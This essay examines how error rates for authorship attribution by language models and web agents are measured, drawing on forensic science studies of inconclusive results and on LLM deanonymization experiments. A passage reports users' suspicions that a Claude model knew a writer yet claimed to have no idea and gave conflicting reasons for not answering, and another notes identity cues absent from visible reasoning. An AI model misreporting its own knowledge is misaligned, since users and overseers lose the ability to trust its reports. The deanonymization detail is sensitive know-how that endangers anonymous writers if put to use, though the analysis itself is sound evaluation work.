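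To limit bias, one protocol he describes has a case manager deal with the client and keep the story of the case from the analyst. The analyst studies texts whose authors are known, lists the features that tell those authors apart, and finalizes the list before seeing the disputed text. Sperry worked in the opposite order, looking for phrases that Victoria Coates shared with the anonymous White House official.

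Even a sound method can fail if it makes a wrong assumption about how a text was written. In a dispute over the Yukos oil company, Russia's experts used authorship analysis to argue that an assistant had written more than half the sections of a $50 billion arbitration award. Grant was one of two linguists who criticized the analysis for assuming that each section had a single author. In 2020 a Dutch appeal court largely agreed with the criticism. The same problem arises when language models are used to attribute text that several people, or a person and a chatbot, wrote together.

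### Testing under the conditions of the case

Ishihara and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* that any validation must reproduce the conditions of the case and use data relevant to that case. They tested what happens when an analyst ignores either requirement.

The researchers imagined a case with a disputed text about beauty products and a known text about films and television. They used Amazon reviews of roughly 700 to 800 words and a statistical model that counts the 140 most common words and punctuation marks. For each pair of reviews, the system produced a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the reviews having one author rather than two. They scored these ratios with a measure called Cllr, on which a perfect system scores zero and one whose ratios are always neutral scores one.

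Under the conditions of the case, the system's average score was 0.78, where lower is better, so it was only modestly useful. It scored 0.53 on reviews of kitchen goods and electronics, two subjects with much more in common than those in the case, and 0.64 on pairs chosen without regard to subject. A court that heard either of these lower figures would think the system better than it was for this case. The mixed test is more worrying because it looks like the fair and thorough choice.

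The other experiment kept the beauty and film reviews as the test but set the system up with reviews on other subjects. The system could still separate same-author pairs from different-author pairs about as well as before, but it assigned the wrong strength to the evidence. With kitchen and electronics reviews as the background data, the average score works out at about 1.29, which is worse than having no system. A test that checked only how well the system ranked the pairs would have missed this problem.

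These results come from one word-counting model tested on one set of reviews, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to language models. Validating a method under casework conditions is also hard, because people's writing changes with topic, audience, mood and device. Ishihara and colleagues leave open which of these a validation must match and how much data it needs. Speech researchers have got further. In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021) describe substantial progress towards making validation under casework conditions a standard part of practice.

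### Evidence from a machine

A court may reject an accurate program's answer if nobody can explain it. Grant describes an English case about a disputed will in which the judge set aside a heavily computational authorship analysis, partly because the expert could not explain how it reached its result. A chatbot's attribution would face the same objection, even if it came with reasons.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses in US federal courts to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. A party might try to avoid this requirement by offering a program's output without an expert witness. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standard, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary released the draft for public comment in August 2025. The rule was not in force in December 2026, and under the rulemaking calendar it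 could not take effect before December 2027, even if the Supreme Court approves it and Congress does not block it.

The rule would apply only to evidence in court, so it would not cover an employer trying to find out who wrote a bad review.

### What carries over to language models

A language model is a black box in PCAST's sense, and much easier to test than a person. Researchers can give it thousands of texts in a day, and they don't have to rely on volunteers to take part and return their answers. But a model can refuse to answer. If it refuses mostly when the author is obscure or the subject is sensitive, the remaining answers are an unrepresentative sample, like those of the 218 firearms examiners.

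Running a model again on the same texts shows how much its answers vary, but it doesn't test the model on any new writers. A second run is also a poor substitute for a second examiner. No two fingerprint examiners made the same false match, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes gave the same wrong name every time Desai and colleagues asked. A different model might be a better check, provided that it doesn't favour the same famous names.

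The greater problem is that the results go out of date. Courts still discuss a fingerprint study from 2011 because examiners work in much the same way today. But Fable did nearly twice as well on Reddit comments as a model less than two months older, and a change of prompt nearly doubled the wrong names it gave for peer reviews. An error rate for "Claude" or "ChatGPT" therefore means very little unless it comes with the version, prompt, tools and type of text.

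Running a new test on a language model takes little time or equipment. Anyone who means to rely on an attribution could first run the same version of the model, with the same prompt, on texts of known authorship that resemble the disputed one, including some by people the system has no chance of naming. Baldwin and colleagues needed 25 pistols, thousands of cartridges and several months to do something similar for one model of gun. For a language model, the hard part is finding suitable texts whose authors are known for certain.

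## Which errors should be counted, and how should "I don't know" be scored?

A wrong name clearly counts as an error. When a system names nobody, it accuses no one but also fails to identify the writer. Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to score that outcome, and the same results can give an error rate of 1% or 35% depending on the scoring rule.

### Two error rates for two kinds of query

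The false match rate (FMR) is the share of matchable queries for which the system names the wrong person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-matchable queries for which it names anyone. In the invented example of the ten anonymous letters, the system named the wrong person for one of the six members' letters, so its FMR was 17%. It named someone for one of the four outsiders' letters, so its FPIR was 25%.

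Each rate has to be measured with its own kind of query. The web agent named the wrong person for 25 of 338 Hacker News users, which is an FMR of 7.4%. All of those users were findable, so the test can't measure FPIR. The FMR is a poor guide to FPIR because an agent that often picks the true author over the wrong candidates may still name the best of those wrong candidates when the true author isn't available.

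Lermen and colleagues used both kinds of query in one experiment. They split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile and tried to match the two. The candidate pool included the later profile for 5,000 users and left it out for another 5,000. They calculated precision from the two error rates but published the recall and precision figures, not the rates.

In biometric standards, such as those for face and fingerprint recognition, "false match rate" has another meaning. It is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. The two meanings can give very different numbers because one search can involve thousands of comparisons. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 1 comparison in 100,000, so its biometric false match rate is 0.001%, and it searches 89,000 accounts, none of which belongs to the author. If the comparisons are independent,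 about 59% of such searches will turn up at least one false match. If the system names someone whenever it finds a match, that percentage is its FPIR.

### Recall at a fixed precision

Privacy researchers often report recall at a fixed precision, such as 90%, instead of either error rate. One reason is that a system can be dangerous even if it rarely succeeds. If it names only 5% of anonymous writers but is nearly always right when it does, it endangers those writers, even though an average over all writers would make it look harmless.

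Lermen and colleagues also argue that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than most, so recall in these tests is likely too high. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to ordinary users still, because a well-calibrated system should be no more likely to guess wrongly about them.

Even if that is true, precision won't stay at 90%. At that setting, the system that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts gave the right name for about 54% of people and a wrong one for about 6%. If it gave the right name for only half that share of ordinary users and still gave a wrong name for 6%, precision would fall to 82%.

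Fixing the precision also makes it easy to overlook a rise in wrong names, because if the share of right names stays the same, a system that correctly names more people also misnames more. Lermen and colleagues ran the Reddit experiment with only the 5,000 matchable users. A version that just searched for similar profiles had a recall of 38.3% at 90% precision. The full version, which also used models to choose and rank the matches, reached 67.3% at the same precision, but the number of wrong names rose from about 213 to about 374.

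The researchers could have used the same improvement to protect people from false matches. At 99% precision, the full version found 38.4% of users, as many as the simpler version found at 90%, but it made about 19 wrong matches instead of 213.

### Forced answers and the c@1 score

Some tests instead tell the system to answer every query. They report its accuracy, which is the share of queries it gets right. This stops a system from scoring well by answering only the easy queries. But accuracy treats a false attribution and an abstention as equally bad, so a system can maximize its expected score by always guessing.

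The PAN authorship contests have used a score called c@1, which gives some credit for leaving a problem unanswered:

c@1 = (c + u × c/n) / n

Here n is the number of problems, c the number answered correctly and u the number left unanswered. Each unanswered problem earns c/n of a point, the share of all problems the system answered correctly. A system that answers every problem therefore scores its accuracy, and one that answers none scores zero.

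Desai and colleagues tried two prompts on 500 published peer reviews, and which prompt did better depends on the score. Demanding a best guess gave slightly higher accuracy than asking the plain question (27% against 26%) but a lower c@1 (30% against 36%). The c@1 ranking seems better, because demanding a guess added 142 wrong names and only 6 right ones.

Still, c@1 rewards guesses that are probably wrong. Starting from the results of the plain question, one more guess would raise the expected score if it had more than an 18% chance of being right. A system tuned to this score would name people who had an 80% chance of not being the author. The score suits PAN's contests better, because many of them ask only whether two texts share an author. Random guessing gets half of those questions right, and a wrong "no" does not attribute a text to the wrong person.

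A simple alternative is to give one point for a right name, nothing for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong name. With a penalty of nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the system has more than a 90% chance of being right. The Hacker News agent would score 226 minus 225, or one point. People will disagree about whether nine points is too harsh or too lenient, but whoever sets the penalty has to say openly how many correct identifications they think are worth one false accusation.

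### The dispute over inconclusives

Forensic examiners can call a comparison inconclusive, declaring neither a match nor an exclusion. In the cartridge-case study by Baldwin and colleagues, examiners did so in 735 of the 2,178 comparisons between cases from different pistols. The researchers did not count inconclusives as errors, because the profession's guidelines allow that answer when the marks are insufficient. But they included all 735 in the total when they calculated the false positive rate of 1.0%.

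Critics think this is too lenient on examiners. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, trace the controversy to 2019, when Dror and Langenburg warned that examiners could answer "inconclusive" to avoid deciding comparisons they ought to be able to decide. A year later, Dror and Scurich proposed counting such answers as errors. A panel of experts, or a study's participants by consensus, would decide which comparisons lacked enough information.

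Faigman and colleagues (2022), in *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed*, compare these studies to a true/false exam. The researchers who fire the test shots know whether the shots came from the same gun, so "I don't know" isn't one of the answers. Scurich wrote in a 2022 commentary, quoted in *The Neglected Error* (2024), that inconclusive answers are not "a pass".

Baldwin and colleagues' data give the critics some support. Of the 218 examiners, 96 called none of their ten non-matching sets inconclusive and 45 called all ten inconclusive. An examiner who calls every set inconclusive can't make a false match, whatever their skill. The sets were much alike, so differences in difficulty can't explain the split. Evasion may not explain it either, because some participants said they were not supposed to declare an exclusion when all the cartridges came from one model of pistol and one type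 of ammunition.

On the other side, Arkes and Koehler argued in 2021 that an inconclusive is a statement that there isn't enough evidence. The examiner makes no claim about which gun fired the shot, so can't be wrong about that. Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives': Divide and Conquer?*, likewise treats it as an abstention. To call it an error, someone has to judge what the examiner should have said, and knowing the true source of the cartridge doesn't settle that.

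Using an expert panel doesn't solve the problem either, because the panel may itself agree on a wrong answer, as Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*. If the panel decides that a comparison should have been called inconclusive, an examiner who correctly declared a match would be marked wrong.

The defenders have the better logical argument, but inconclusives aren't necessarily harmless or neutral. In a study by Guyll and colleagues, 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons and gave an inconclusive for 6.5% of the pairs from the same gun and 35.9% of the pairs from different guns. An inconclusive therefore raised the odds that the guns were different by a factor of about 5.6. A jury would probably take "inconclusive" to favour neither side, when it was evidence for the defendant.

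Leaving inconclusive answers out of the calculation raised examiners' measured success rate at recognizing different guns from 63.5% to 99.1%.

Fingerprint examiners show the opposite pattern. Luby and Kadane (2025) reanalysed the FBI's fingerprint study in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* and found that examiners were 2.2 times as likely to reach no conclusion when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers. So "I don't know" can be evidence for or against a common source, depending on the field. Its frequency also varies widely between regions with different training and reporting norms, as Hofmann and colleagues found in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*.

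Laboratory rules can badly distort error rates that leave out inconclusive answers. The FBI doesn't let its firearms examiners exclude a gun on the basis of fine marks alone unless they have a gun of the same make and model available, and other laboratories may have similar rules. FBI examiners did not take part in the bullet study by Chumbley and colleagues, but Luby and Kadane found a group of participants who never made that kind of exclusion. These examiners made false matches in only 0.4% of their comparisons of bullets from different guns, but their false positive rate becomes 100% if inconclusives are left out, because the false matches are the only answers that remain.

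There is a similar dispute over handwriting, perhaps the closest forensic field to authorship. In one study, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly declared 114 definite matches, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued for excluding inconclusive decisions from the total, which raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted inconclusives as neither errors nor correct answers, and that Kukucka's figure was one of many they had reported.

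That is a small difference, but Kukucka had another complaint that matters more for chatbots. The study counted a wrong match as an error only if the examiner was definite, not if they said the samples were "probably" by the same writer. Hicklin and colleagues replied that examiners use the two answers to express different strengths of opinion. That is reasonable, but someone a chatbot wrongly names as "probably" the author may still lose a job, so a test of chatbots should count those errors too.

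### Two ways out

Luby and Kadane suggest looking at who gives the inconclusives. If two of eight examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six never do, the examiners are the cause. If all eight agree that the same one of four items is inconclusive, the item is the cause. Real studies fall in between, so Luby and Kadane divide the responsibility according to how much the rate of inconclusives varies between examiners and between items, and treat the examiners' portion as potential errors.

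Biedermann welcomes the analysis but worries that it implicitly accepts that an inconclusive result can be an error. If no single inconclusive result is an error, it is hard to see how a certain proportion of them could be.

The method would be useful for language models even if nobody used it to calculate an error rate. Researchers could give the same texts to several models. If every model abstained on a text, that text would probably contain too few clues. If one model abstained on a text that the others could attribute, the cause would be that model.

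Swofford and colleagues propose publishing all the counts instead of seeking a single error rate. They imagine a method that calls every comparison inconclusive, which would be useless despite its 0% error rate. They also describe two methods that each make 1% false matches and 1% false exclusions. Inconclusive results are four times as common when the sources differ with one method, and four times as common when the sources are the same with the other. Someone who saw only the error rates would think the methods were equivalent.

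Some researchers argue that an inconclusive result is neither correct nor incorrect, but can be inappropriate if the examiner didn't follow the method's rules. It is easy to check whether the rules were followed for a matching system with a minimum confidence score, which should abstain only when its score is below the minimum. It is harder for a chatbot, which usually has no written rule about when to give a name.

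### The same rules applied to Hacker News

Luby and Kadane set out four scoring rules for forensic studies. The table shows the scores under each rule for Baldwin and colleagues' comparisons of different pistols and for the web agent's results for Hacker News users.

| How to score "I don't know" | Cartridge cases from different pistols | Hacker News users |
|---|---|---|
| Not an error, but keep it in the total | 1.0% (22 of 2,178) | 7.4% (25 of 338) |
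| Leave it out | 1.5% (22 of 1,443) | 10% (25 of 251) |
| Half an error | 17.9% (389.5 of 2,178) | 20% (68 of 338) |
| An error | 34.8% (757 of 2,178) | 33% (111 of 338) |

The rule for counting inconclusives matters far less for Baldwin and colleagues' comparisons of cartridge cases from the same pistol, because only 11 of those 1,090 comparisons were inconclusive. The false negative rate is 0.4% if inconclusives are not counted as errors and 1.4% if they are.

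The two columns aren't quite alike. The correct answer for the cartridge cases was always "no match", as it is for a non-matchable query, but the Hacker News users could all be found, so every abstention was a missed identification. An examiner can also choose between "these don't match" and "I can't tell", whereas a system that names nobody may do so for either reason. This hardly matters for a non-matchable query, because naming nobody is right in both cases.

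The best Hacker News figure to use depends on who is using it. For a person the agent has named, or an employer looking at that name, the best figure is 10%, the share of the agent's names that were wrong. That share excludes the 86 users for whom the agent named nobody. It applies to a real case only if the real queries resemble those in the test.

A person who is hiding should look at the 33%. They stay hidden if the agent gives up, and they also stay hidden if it names someone else, so for them both outcomes are successes. (The someone else may disagree.)

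The 7.4% is useful to someone about to run the system on a large batch of texts, and to anyone deciding whether to allow that, because it means about 74 false attributions per thousand queries like these. The user will also want to know that the agent named nobody about a quarter of the time. Probably nobody needs the 20%. Luby and Kadane offer half credit as an estimate between two extremes, but the midpoint isn't meaningful here because the extremes measure different things.

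None of these figures measures the risk to a bystander whom no system has yet named. That risk depends on how many queries people run and on whether systems keep wrongly naming the same people.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model may name nobody because it doesn't recognize the writer, or because its developer trained it to protect anonymity. The two cases usually look the same in the counts. For the scientists' interviews, Lermen and colleagues report "22 refusals or abstentions" without separating them. In their Reddit experiment, a model refused to summarize the comments of 83 users because of inappropriate content, and the researchers removed those users from the test.

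Users' reports about two versions of Claude show how hard it is to tell from outside whether a model is unable to identify a writer or is declining to. One person with a small online presence found that Claude Opus 4.7 reliably named them from new writing. Another user counted four successes and four failures. When Opus 4.8 came out, the first person found that it refused much more often and that its guesses were always wrong. But a better-known writer reported that Opus 4.8 had recognized them from 500 words of an unpublished post. Given another of that writer's texts, which Opus 4.7 had identified correctly, Opus 4.8 first declined to guess and then left the writer out of a list of twenty names.

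Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the newer model to withhold answers it could give. One had seen Claude's reasoning come very close to the real author before it answered that it had no idea. Others thought Opus 4.8 was just weaker in some ways, and pointed to a lower score on an unrelated benchmark. The model's own explanation didn't settle the question, because one user reported that it gave both unwillingness and inability as reasons for not doing the task.

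Each of these people tried only a few texts, and they used different prompts, so their reports are inconclusive. Whatever the cause, the problem doesn't seem to have lasted, since the later Claude Opus 5.5 did well on the ICML reviews.

The reason a model abstains matters to the anonymous writer but not to a bystander, who goes unnamed either way. If the model can't recognize the writer's prose, the writer has some protection, at least until a better model is released. If the model recognizes the writer but declines to say so, they are safe only until the developer changes its policy or someone tries a model that will name them.

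Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately. To check whether they have labeled refusals correctly, they could, for example, add newly digitized letters by writers who died long ago, since naming those writers would expose nobody. They could use familiarity ratings like those of Desai and colleagues to pair each dead writer with an equally familiar living one. If a model readily named the dead writers but hardly ever named the living ones, it would probably be refusing to name the living ones, whatever reason it gave.

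## Where can a test get its true answers?

To score a name as right or wrong, a tester has to know who wrote the text, but anonymous writers who hide well leave no record of that. Researchers therefore test systems on people who didn't hide, on invented people, or on strangers whose identities they try to confirm afterwards. Each choice affects how many false attributions they find.

### Accounts that named their owners

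Lermen and colleagues started with Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model then deleted any details that led directly to the user, such as personal websites, usernames and code repositories, and replaced the names of projects the user had founded with general descriptions. It kept universities, hobbies, local businesses and colleagues' names, because searching for any one of these doesn't lead directly to the user.

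People who link to their LinkedIn profile have little reason to withhold other identifying details, such as their employers, cities and projects. Deleting the link afterwards leaves any such details in the text.

The answer key can also be incomplete. Of the 987 people in the LinkedIn matching experiment, eight had linked more than one Hacker News account, and the researchers found four more accounts through clues such as matching names and employers. If the system found an account the researchers had missed, they would count a correct attribution as false. This was probably rare, but at the strictest setting they counted only four or five matches as wrong, so even two such cases would noticeably change the measured error rate.

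### One history, split in two

Splitting one account's history in two gives a more reliable answer key. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments by date, they left a one-year gap to keep the system from matching the halves through mentions of the same news. For the film experiment, they separated each user's comments in the main film forum from those in five smaller forums.

Both splits leave some people out of the test. The split by time includes only people who posted for at least three years and wrote at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. The split by forum left out everyone whose two halves had no film in common, since no method could match them on films alone. Outside a test, the excluded people would still be among the queries, and a system could still name somebody for them.

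The two halves are also more alike than two real accounts might be, because the people in these experiments weren't hiding from anyone. Someone who opens a second account to hide may change the subject and the tone. The right answer is therefore easier to pick out than it would be in a real case, which probably lowers the number of wrong names as well as raising recall.

Ko and colleagues instead made noisy copies of users' records from an old Netflix dataset. They took between two and eight of a user's film ratings, changed each rating by one star with a 50% chance, and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The system then had to find that user among 1,000. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time. These figures depend on how much noise the researchers added, and a person's real second account is not a noisy copy of their first.

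### Private records and volunteers

The ICML peer reviews are probably the best source so far. The reviewers expected to stay anonymous, and the conference had recorded their names. But they were all researchers in one field, and many had published papers that a model could learn from. Only one member of the team could see the data, so outsiders can't check the scoring. The conference also recorded only who submitted each review, and that person may have had help writing it.

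Writers can also test systems on their own work, as Kelsey Piper did with her unpublished column. Desai and colleagues collected 398 private reviews from four members of their own team and two doctoral students. The answers are certain and everyone has agreed to take part. But people who volunteer tend to study AI or write about it. People who try a chatbot on their own prose are also more likely to report the result publicly if it identifies them correctly.

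### Invented people

When researchers invent a case, they know the true answer for certain. In Ko and colleagues' InferLink benchmark, two unusual details single out the person who appears in both tables. The researchers left near-duplicates, people who almost fit, to future work. False attributions are most likely with near-duplicates, so InferLink is better for measuring whether a model will link someone than how often it links the wrong person.

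Invented tables are also very different from real prose. A simulated interview, in which a model plays a made-up scientist, would be more similar, but an agent would find no papers or staff page for the scientist unless the tester invented those too. Lermen and colleagues say it isn't clear how to build realistic synthetic data for this task.

### Checking the answer by hand

Three teams ran agents on Anthropic's interviews with scientists, and each had to judge for itself whether the names its agents gave were right. This check is circular because the agent looks for someone who fits the transcript, and a researcher then checks whether that person fits the transcript.

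Suppose an interview reveals a scientist's field, method, type of employer and career stage, and four scientists in the world fit all of these. The agent finds one of them, perhaps the one with the best web page. The researcher compares that person's work with the transcript, and everything fits. The other three would have fit too, so the chance that the name is right is still about one in four.

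Someone checking by hand can therefore reject a name much more easily than confirm one. Unless Lermen and colleagues were wrong to reject two of the names, their agent made at least two false attributions. Li compared methods, timelines and the make-up of research teams. A match on many unusual details is good evidence, so most of Li's six matches are probably right. But Li kept rerunning the search until it produced no new "very high" matches, which gave plausible wrong papers more chances to turn up.

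Ko and colleagues picked 40 AOL search histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs, institutions or niche interests, and counted a name only if public evidence supported it. They had a better check for the ChatGPT conversations, which came from a group of at most 12 possible users within their own organisation. The agent named a member of the group, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. But colleagues share an employer and often a city and a research topic, so the agent could have named the wrong colleague and still passed the check.

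One partial remedy would be to give the agent half of a transcript and use the other half to check its answer. A stranger who fits the first half by chance probably won't fit the second, though a close collaborator may fit both. Asking the person named would settle more cases, but it would tell them that someone had tried to unmask them, and they might deny that the transcript is theirs.

### Does the rate of wrong guesses carry over?

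Even if their tests overstate recall, Lermen and colleagues expect a well-calibrated system's rate of wrong guesses to carry over to ordinary users.

This is partly true. A careful user gives an agent less evidence, and an agent with little evidence should abstain. The agent tested on the Reddit career posters mostly did, and named the wrong person for only one of the 36. Desai and colleagues found something similar when they simply asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written a text. The replies that named nobody were mostly for texts by less familiar writers.

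But calling the system "well-calibrated" assumes much of what still needs to be shown. A system will abstain on a profile with few details only if its confidence falls when there is less evidence, and these researchers tested theirs on people who had revealed a lot. A few vague details can also fit many people, and a system may treat a lack of contradictions as a good match.

The agent's rate of false attribution also varied between groups. It named the wrong person for 3% of the career posters, 7% of the Hacker News users and 20% of the academics. The two Reddit groups are small, so luck may explain part of the gap. Still, if the rate can vary this much among people who were all easy to verify, there is little reason to assume that any of these figures applies to people who hide.

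The film experiment could provide a better test. At 90% precision, the system correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two halves shared one film and 48.1% of those whose halves shared ten or more. The group figures add up to the overall one, so the system seems to have used one minimum score for every group. The paper doesn't break down the 90 or so wrong matches by group. If users with one shared film had no more wrong matches per query than the rest, that would support the argument.

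Even that would leave out people the system cannot find. The web-agent tests on Hacker News and Reddit included no such people, so the claim that the agent's error rate also applies to them is untested.

### Answers that leak into the test

The answer may have been in a model's training data. Desai and colleagues took their public texts from after 22 September 2026, the day Claude Opus 5.5 came out. They don't fully trust a model's official knowledge cutoff, because it generally covers only the first stage of training and developers may add newer material later. By their standard, the public texts are safe for Opus 5.5 but not quite for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after they had finished collecting. Fable's official cutoff is June 2026, so the texts probably weren't in its training data.

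Lermen and colleagues have a harder problem, because they suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit. A model may therefore have memorized a LinkedIn link that was later deleted from a test profile. They argue that memorization can't explain all of their results, because the system did better when its models reasoned for longer.

Desai and colleagues' results weaken that argument. Their models had only one text and their own memory to work from, and longer reasoning helped them too, perhaps by aiding recall. Fable's success rate on Reddit users it rated as a little familiar rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

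The original Hacker News page, including the link, may also still be online, and an agent that found it could read the answer there. A writer who has kept their accounts separate has no such page, so a test with this leak will overstate recall and may understate false attributions.

The session can also reveal who the writer is, as happened when a program quoted the account holder's email address to Desai and colleagues. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report in *User awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in what the model reads, and that folder names and saved notes can also identify the user. When the researchers gave Claude the names and professions of famous users, it could recall specific achievements for 61–71% of them.

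A tester can't count on spotting such a leak in the model's reasoning. On tasks unrelated to authorship, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude treated some well-known AI researchers differently from ordinary users, yet the user's identity appeared in its visible reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The risk is greatest for writers who test their own prose, because the account holder is the right answer. The leak could also cause a false attribution if they paste in someone else's text.

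Testing web agents is also difficult because search results change. One of the scientists in Li's study probably had a paper still under review, and once it appears, that interview becomes much easier to match. Pages also disappear, which makes it harder to confirm names from the 2006 AOL data. If one agent does better than another did six months earlier, changes to the web may explain the improvement as much as differences between the agents do. Testers could run both on the same day and save the pages each one opened, but the saved pages can't show what a different search would have found.

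### Many texts by one writer

If a system can identify a writer from one text, it can probably identify them from another. Ten texts by one person therefore provide less evidence of how well it will identify other writers than ten texts by ten people.

Suppose a test has 100 texts, ten by each of ten writers, and the system names the wrong person for 20 of them. If the texts were independent, the 95% interval for the rate of wrong names would be 13% to 29%. But if all 20 errors come from two writers whom the system gets wrong every time, the sample is effectively ten people with two failures, and the interval is 6% to 51%, nearly three times as wide.

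Most cases fall somewhere in between. A standard correction estimates how many independent texts a test is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of texts, m is the number per writer, and ρ is how alike the results are for texts by the same writer. If ρ is 0, those results are no more alike than results for texts by different people, and the effective sample size is the full 100. If ρ is 1, all of a writer's texts have the same result, and the effective sample size is ten. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 18, and the interval is 8% to 43%.

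Only six people wrote the 398 private reviews. Fable named the right reviewer for 56% of the reviews, with an interval of 51% to 61% if every review counts as independent. If each person counts equally, the figure is 49%, which is outside that interval. Opus 5.5 was right about 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior writers and 23% of those by the other four, so the result for a seventh writer is very hard to predict.

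The interval for Fable's success rate on comments by very active Reddit users is also calculated as if every comment were independent, though some probably share an author. InferLink likewise uses each of 60 pairs of tables three times to make its 180 cases.

To avoid this mistake, researchers can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole writers instead of single texts. Desai and colleagues may have done this for a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews, because their margin is 2.5 percentage points and treating the reviews as independent would give about 2.2. They also report success rates by author for most of their other sets, which more studies should do.

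### Queries with no right answer on the open web

A tester using a fixed collection can remove the right answer from it, as Lermen and colleagues did in one of their Reddit experiments. Ko and colleagues could do the same by deleting one record from each pair of tables.

When a model works from memory, there is no list to edit, but its familiarity ratings can be used instead. Fable never correctly identified the ICML reviewers whose names it had rated 0, so their reviews are close to non-matchable. The share of those reviews for which it named anyone would be a fair estimate of its false positive identification rate.

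Testers can't remove a person from the web, so they need another method for testing a web agent. There seem to be three options, and none of the published agent tests has used any of them.

Testers could collect writing samples from volunteers with almost no online presence. Any name the agent gave other than the volunteer's would be false. Testers should decide who qualifies before the run, for example by searching for each volunteer by name. Otherwise, they could dismiss anyone the agent identified as having been findable all along. However, these volunteers may not write like a whistleblower who has a full LinkedIn page and is careful about what they reveal.

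Testers could instead hide every page about the author from the agent's search results. The same text could then serve in both kinds of test, once with those pages available and once without, which would show what the agent does when it can no longer find the right answer. But a colleague's page or an old conference programme might still mention the author, and the model might have learned about the author in training.

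Simulated interviews would be the cheapest option. The scientist in the interview doesn't exist, so any name the agent gives is false. But an agent might abstain only because the interview reads like a fake, and its error rate would then look too low. The people it did name would be real, so testers would have to keep those names private.

With any method, testers also have to decide how closely the wrong answers should resemble the right one. The FBI's fingerprint study included look-alike prints, and the equivalent here might be a text by an unpublished student in a large laboratory where everyone else publishes on the same project. A test full of such students would produce many false attributions, while a test of people with unusual lives might produce few. Nobody knows which test better represents the anonymous writers people will ask about.

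It isn't always clear who counts as absent. The whistleblower with the LinkedIn page is on the web, but if nothing in the text connects to that page, an agent could find them only by luck. A better agent might notice a connection that today's agents miss, or a new page might supply one. Two careful testers could therefore classify the same query differently, and one would count an error towards the false match rate while the other would count it towards the false positive identification rate.

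## What does a match mean when the author may not be findable?

A closed-set test measures precision only for authors the system could find, but real anonymous texts also come from people with no public profile. Precision falls as the share of queries written by such people grows, and Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the size of this drop.

### A formula for precision

The formula uses π, the share of queries that are matchable, and three rates: recall (TPR), the false match rate (FMR) for matchable queries, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for non-matchable ones. The invented case of the ten anonymous letters shows where each part comes from. Members of the association wrote six of the ten, so π is 0.6. The system named the right member for half of those six, so right names make up 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 of all the letters. It named the wrong member for one of the six,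 which adds 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. It named someone for one of the four outsiders' letters, which adds 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. Precision is the right names divided by all the names, 0.3/0.5, or 60%. In general:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Because each rate depends on only one kind of query, a tester can measure the three rates once and calculate the precision for any mix of queries. If members had written only 6 of every 100 letters, the same system's precision would be 11%.

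For the 338 Hacker News users, the web agent's recall was 67% and its FMR was 7.4%. Nobody has measured its FPIR, but suppose it names someone for 5% of unmatchable queries. If it gets 1,000 queries and 100 are matchable, it will give the right name for 67 of those 100 and a wrong one for about 7. It will also name someone for 45 of the 900 unmatchable queries. In total, it will give about 119 names, of which 67 are right, so its precision will be 56%, compared with 90% in the published test.

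The table gives the agent's precision for other values of π and FPIR.

| Share of queries that are matchable (π) | FPIR 0.1% | FPIR 1% | FPIR 5% | FPIR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 71% |
| 10% | 89% | 80% | 56% | 26% |
| 1% | 79% | 39% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

An FPIR of 5% is a guess, and the true rate may be higher. The agent failed to identify 111 of the Hacker News users and named the wrong person for 25 of them (23%). The same calculation gives 42% for the Reddit academics (5 of 12) and 4% for the career posters (1 of 27). All these people were findable in principle, but the agent missed them, so they are probably the closest published comparison to people it can't find. But someone with no web presence may also reveal less in their posts, which may lead the agent to abstain more often.

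When matchable queries are rare, getting better at telling candidates apart hardly improves precision. With π at 1% and an FPIR of 5%, an agent that never named the wrong person for a matchable query would still have only 12% precision. Cutting the FPIR to 0.1% would raise precision to 79%, even if the agent confused candidates as often as before.

### One matchable query in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues tested about 5,000 each of matchable and non-matchable queries in their experiment on Reddit histories split by date. From the results, they calculated that the system would still have a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision if only one query in 10,000 were matchable. They call this trend surprising and conjecture that such systems could find the few identifiable people even where almost nobody is identifiable.

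The paper doesn't give the FPIR behind this claim, but we can use the formula to work out how low it would have to be. (This calculation is not Lermen and colleagues' own.) Out of a million queries, 100 would be matchable, and at 9% recall the system would name nine of them correctly. For 90% precision, it could then give only one wrong name. Even if it never misidentified a matchable author, it could name someone for only one of the other 999,900 queries, so the FPIR would have to be about one in a million.

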